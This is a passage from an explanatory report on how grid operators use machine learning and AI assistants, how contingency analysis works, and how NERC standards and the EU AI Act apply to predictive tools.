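Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose giving the operator more influence over the search. They asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that operators decide differently depending on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. In the proposed design, an operator dealing with a sudden outage could limit the search to one region and ask for an answer within five minutes. A day ahead, the operator could compare plans for several weather forecasts and have the software test each plan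 against the others.

Researchers could test automation bias directly with an existing tool. They could show operators simulated overloads with recommendations, including some that would make the overloads worse, and count how often the operators followed the harmful ones. Repeating the test without the tool would show whether its good advice prevented more failures than its bad advice caused.

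## What control rooms use and what rules apply

No grid operator has been documented relying on a machine-learning model to predict cascades. The machine-learning tools in daily use mostly forecast demand, generation and equipment faults, and most assistants that answer operators' questions are still in trials. Control rooms use contingency analysis, a calculation that requires no model training, to find out whether the next failure could overload the grid.

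### Forecasts in daily use

ERCOT runs the grid for 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the operator's machine-learning tools, two of which are in use. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, individually and in total. The other forecasts the demand of large loads that can cut their consumption quickly, such as cryptocurrency mines.

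Both tools cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The tool averages forecasts from seven models, including a random forest. A separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

Operators need to know a battery's charge because its rated power does not show how long it can supply that power. A 100 MW battery that holds 200 MWh when full can run at full power for two hours, but at a quarter charge it lasts only 30 minutes. An operator who counted on 100 MW throughout a three-hour evening peak would run short.

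Utilities have forecast demand and renewable output for decades. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Idaho National Laboratory, reports that machine-learning models now often outperform the older statistical ones. These forecasts help operators prepare for a heavily loaded grid, but they don't show what would happen if a line tripped.

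Other tools predict local failures. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to find neighbourhood transformers that are about to fail. Stewart and colleagues cite figures of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. Both figures must be estimates, because prevented outages can't be observed. Pacific Gas and Electric in California uses a form of trigger forecasting, predicting storm outages so that it can position repair crews in advance.

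ERCOT lists 14 more uses that it might adopt, such as tracing the source of oscillations and predicting when power plants will break down. The list does not include cascade prediction. "Blackout prediction and prevention" appears only in a separate table of possible uses of neural networks across the industry.

### Assistants on trial

During a disturbance, operators can receive more data than they have time to read. CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and mental load among the problems that machine learning might ease. Several organisations are now trying language models for this purpose.

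The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms. For example, an operator can ask it to find voltage alarms or "chattering" alarms, which keep switching on and off. It shows the results in a table and a network diagram, with an explanation generated by a language model. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions.

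EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers). That is plausible for a table taken straight from a database, but less convincing for the written explanation. The model could also misread the question and fetch correct data for the wrong hour. The early public test version covers a single substation, and EPRI names no control room that uses it.

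The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is working on a more ambitious assistant called eGridGPT, which it covered in a 2024 report on generative AI for grid operations. A language model would suggest actions, a simulation would test them and the operator would decide. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists principles for running a reliable organisation, including deference to expertise and a reluctance to simplify. An assistant that gave short, confident answers could easily work against both.

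California's grid operator, CAISO, is testing a commercial assistant called Genie, which pulls the important facts out of outage reports and links them to weather and grid data. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, has experimented with several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

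The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national programme launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, belongs with the research proposals, not the tools already in use.

| Tool | Latest reported status | Task | Predicts cascades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts | Daily use | Forecast stored energy and demand | No |
| Entergy Louisiana's transformer monitoring | Daily use | Find transformers close to failure | No |
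| ERCOT's price-anomaly detector | In development | Find errors in market data | No |
| Genie at CAISO | Trial | Sort and summarise outage reports | No |
| aLLarMa | Public test version | Answer questions about alarms | No |
| eGridGPT | Research | Suggest actions and simulate them | Not its main task |

EPRI is also developing Raphson, an assistant for engineers who plan the grid. After an engineer approves the scope of the work, Raphson sets up and runs batches of simulations and writes reports. In one experiment, it checks relays across a wide area and then examines in detail every relay that would operate incorrectly. This check could help prevent cascades, though it does not predict them.

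### How contingency analysis works

Contingency analysis starts with a state estimator, a program that works out the grid's present voltages and flows from many imperfect measurements. Suppose meters at a junction show 100 MW arriving on one line, and 60 MW and 28 MW leaving on two others. The power that arrives must also leave, so at least one meter is wrong. The estimator looks for the state of the grid, *x*, that minimises

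Σᵢ ( (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)) / *σ*ᵢ )²

where *z*ᵢ is the reading of meter *i*, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that meter should show in state *x*, and *σ*ᵢ is its typical error. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 96 MW arriving and 64 MW and 32 MW leaving. If a fourth meter at the far end of the last line shows 40 MW, the estimator has good reason to discard the reading of 28.

The program then goes through a list of contingencies. It removes each one from the model in turn and calculates the new flows. A quick approximation for the flow on line *l* after the loss of line *k* is

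new flow on *l* = *f*ₗ + *d*ₗₖ *f*ₖ

where *f* is a line's present flow and *d*ₗₖ is the share of line *k*'s flow that would shift to line *l*. Suppose line A carries 400 MW, line B carries 500 MW, and 60 per cent of A's flow would shift to B. Losing A would leave 740 MW on B. If B's emergency limit is 700 MW, the program warns the operator, who can fix the problem before anything fails. Cutting B's present flow by 40 MW would be enough, as would cutting A's by about 67 MW.

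Control rooms repeat this process every few minutes, with a full alternating-current calculation for at least the most serious cases. The result lists the limits the grid would exceed after the first loss. It generally does not show whether a second line would then trip, or what would trip after that. Operators don't need to know this if they can resolve every warning in time, so a cascade predictor would be most useful when they can't, or when several unrelated losses happen at once.

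Contingency analysis has two advantages over the learned models in research papers. It uses the present layout of the grid, so it needs no retraining when a line is out for maintenance. An engineer can also trace each warning to a particular outage and limit.

Contingency analysis depends on good data. On 14 August 2003, the state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator for much of the American Midwest, stopped giving valid results at 12:15 because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the timer that ran the program every five minutes back on. Then another line tripped, and its missing status made the results invalid again. According to the US-Canadian Task Force, MISO had no effective contingency analysis until 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped.

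Learned models may become part of this process. ERCOT has a program that looks for generator settings that would keep the grid within its limits after each contingency. Because the program is slow, ERCOT has to restrict what it studies in real time, and it thinks machine learning might allow a broader range of studies. The learned model would stand in for a conventional calculation and leave the contingency list in place.

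### Which uses are most dangerous

Stewart and colleagues assessed 11 uses of AI on the grid against ten kinds of attack or failure, such as false input data, poisoned training data and a compromised supplier. They judged the consequences by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to life, cost, and how hard the system would become to understand. They also rated the consequences of not using AI. The table shows three uses for which they give both ratings.

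| Use | Consequence if the AI fails | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous grid control means software that changes protection settings and reacts to frequency and voltage without waiting for a human. False measurements could make it split the grid when nothing was wrong. Several such controllers could also respond to the same event at once and destabilise the frequency or voltage. Stewart and colleagues warn that wrong decisions by AI in protective relays could lead to cascading outages.

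The ratings are judgements, not estimates based on accident records, and Stewart and colleagues caution that the danger of a given use may depend on how a utility sets it up. The appendices also contain mistakes, such as cyber-security entries that describe market bidding in one table and thermostats in another. The overall order is still reasonable, because software that acts on the grid can do harm before anyone has checked its decision.

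Cascade prediction is not among the 11 uses. A predictor that only advised operators would probably rank near fault location, since a wrong answer would send people to the wrong problem. One that disconnected lines or customers by itself would count as autonomous grid control. The fastest cascades leave no time for a human to check anything, so they are where a learned predictor could save the most time and where its mistakes would be most dangerous.

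### Fallbacks and human judgement

Stewart and colleagues want people to approve the AI's recommendations in high-consequence uses. They say every system should have an off-switch and a smooth way back to manual or traditional control. If the output falls outside normal bounds or the model's reported confidence is low, control should return to an operator or to conservative fixed rules. No AI system should be solely responsible for a critical function. They also recommend a "watchdog", a separate program that monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

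A watchdog would have helped in 2003 even without AI. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and its operators took more than an hour to realise they were no longer receiving alarms.

The low-confidence rule is harder to apply because a model can fail without a timely warning, as agents in the French contest sometimes did. Testing each recommended action with a conventional flow calculation is safer because it doesn't rely on the model's own confidence estimate.

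Stewart and colleagues suggest first running a new tool in "shadow mode", where it makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Operators would then approve its recommendations one by one, and automation would follow only after clear success, such as being right 99 per cent of the time in the pilot. That test is sensible for load forecasts and routine voltage adjustments but far too weak for a cascade predictor, because cascades are so rare that a model that never predicted one would pass. The pilot would need simulated emergencies and separate counts of missed cascades and false alarms.

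The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in grid operations in 2024. Stewart and colleagues list it among works that describe common pitfalls. They also cite a NERC warning that people often wrongly assume an AI system reasons as they do, so they want tools to show the main factors behind a recommendation and how certain it is. An explanation such as "line B would exceed its limit if line A tripped" is useful because an operator can check it.

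Manual fallback also requires operators who can still work without the tool. Those who rarely do so may lose the skill to replace it or to notice its mistakes. Stewart and colleagues recommend continued training in core power-system operations alongside training on the new tools.

Different control rooms may also adopt AI at different speeds. Stewart and colleagues cite a study by the research organisation RAND that found decisions can become misaligned when only some operators have AI assistance. Neighbouring operators can misunderstand each other even without AI, as the Swiss and Italian control centres did in 2003, so they need shared procedures as much as shared tools.

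### Drift, bad data and dependence on one vendor

A learned model becomes less accurate when the grid changes after training, a problem known as drift. Data centres are a current cause because their demand depends more on how much computing their customers want than on the weather or the time of day, so a forecast trained before they opened may be wrong. Stewart and colleagues suggest flagging inputs outside the range of the training data, and retraining or rechecking models perhaps once a year and after major changes to the system. Once a year could be far too infrequent for a cascade predictor, since the grid's layout can change in a day.

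Retraining can make a model worse if the new data include people's reactions to it. For example, if technicians wrongly dismiss a certain kind of fault, the next version may stop flagging it. Utilities need to test each new version on old cases with known answers before putting it into service.

An attacker could falsify the measurements a model receives during operation, or poison its training data so that it learns the wrong response. Poisoning is harder to notice because the model may behave normally until a particular situation arises. Conventional tools are also vulnerable to false measurements. In the junction example, an attacker could change the readings from 100, 60 and 40 MW to 150, 110 and 40 MW and still pass the estimator's balance check, because the flows would add up. Comparing readings mainly catches faulty meters, so utilities also have to authenticate their sensors and protect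 the data on the way to the control room.

A meter reading of zero may mean that a line carries no power or that the meter is offline. If the meter is offline, a machine-learning model that treats the zero as a real measurement could wrongly classify the line as tripped. Stewart and colleagues want engineers who know the equipment to prepare the data with data scientists, and they want systems to switch to backup data when a sensor fails. ERCOT calls much of its data incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access, and says that fixing this should be its top priority.

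Simulated training data avoid gaps but introduce errors of their own. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracies and tolerances of simulations at around 10 per cent. If a line is loaded to 95 per cent of its limit, an error of that size could determine whether the simulator trips it and starts a cascade.

Large utilities can build and test their own tools, but small ones usually buy them and often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change them. A supplier may depend on another company's model, cloud service or specialised chips, and it may go out of business while the utility still needs support. If an AI tool contributes to an outage, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

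If several neighbouring operators relied on the same vendor's cascade predictor, a faulty update could also mislead all of them at once. Keeping contingency analysis on separate software would limit the damage, but a second predictor built on the same underlying model would not.

### What NERC's standards require

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States when the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them. They require transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the grid at least once every 30 minutes, using real-time data. The assessment must cover present conditions and those that would follow a contingency. It must account for demand, generation, equipment ratings, lines out of service and the condition of protection systems. The control room must also have certified operators.

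The standards do not prescribe the software, so a learned model could in principle contribute to the assessment. An outside company may provide the assessment, but the operator remains responsible for it. A model that could not represent current line outages would not meet the requirement by itself, even if it scored well on a test grid.

Other standards cover data and simulation models. FERC approved revised versions of several in early 2026. The revisions are meant to ensure that planners and operators have the data and models they need (Federal Register, 2026). These models are mathematical descriptions of grid equipment, not learned models. NERC requires planners to compare their system models with the system's recorded behaviour, but it has no equivalent standard for checking a learned predictor against real events.

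NERC's cyber-security standards, known as CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection), apply to computer systems whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A predictor that guided emergency decisions could fall under them, while one that engineers used only for next year's plans probably would not. The standards restrict access, control software changes and address risks from suppliers. ERCOT said in 2025 that NERC might have to revise some CIP definitions before operators could properly use cloud computing for critical systems.

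FERC has since approved changes that allow new technologies, including virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers. The approval took effect on 26 May 2026. The new standards let companies depart from some requirements when a system cannot meet them. FERC was concerned that companies could decide for themselves when a system qualifies, and told NERC to develop clear criteria for oversight and alternative safeguards.

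None of this sets a minimum recall for a learned model, a maximum rate of false alarms or a schedule for retraining. Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid in all scenarios. A utility could therefore follow every cyber-security rule and still run a model that makes bad predictions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the AI system itself. It classes a system as "high-risk" if the system is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category could therefore include prediction tools for most of the coupled networks that researchers study.

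The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, which helps to interpret the law, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Examples include systems that monitor water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count.

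A learned relay that disconnected lines to prevent damage would probably be a safety component, while a demand forecast used for buying electricity probably would not. An advisory cascade predictor is a borderline case. Its supplier could argue that it does not protect the grid "directly" because an operator decides what to do. But the Act has no general exemption for tools that only advise, and a water-pressure monitor may also just alert someone to a problem.

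A narrower exemption covers systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The system must also have a limited role, such as a preparatory task. A surrogate model that selected which outages to simulate in full might qualify, although engineers would never see the outages it rejected. A tool that selected which customers an operator should disconnect would be much less likely to qualify. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

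The classification may depend on details that are still changing. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, clarifies the Act's scope. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reported that guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were in draft before the amendment was adopted.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and protect the system against errors and data poisoning. They must also design for human oversight, and the oversight rules specifically mention automation bias. The Act covers several matters that NERC's standards leave open, but like them it sets no numerical target for a cascade predictor.

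These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports, are:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list, including safety components in electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
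| AI built into products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the new date are generally exempt from the obligations unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining a learned predictor on new data alone may not count as such a change, but adding voltage as an input after the Iberian blackout, or allowing an advisory tool to switch lines, might well count.
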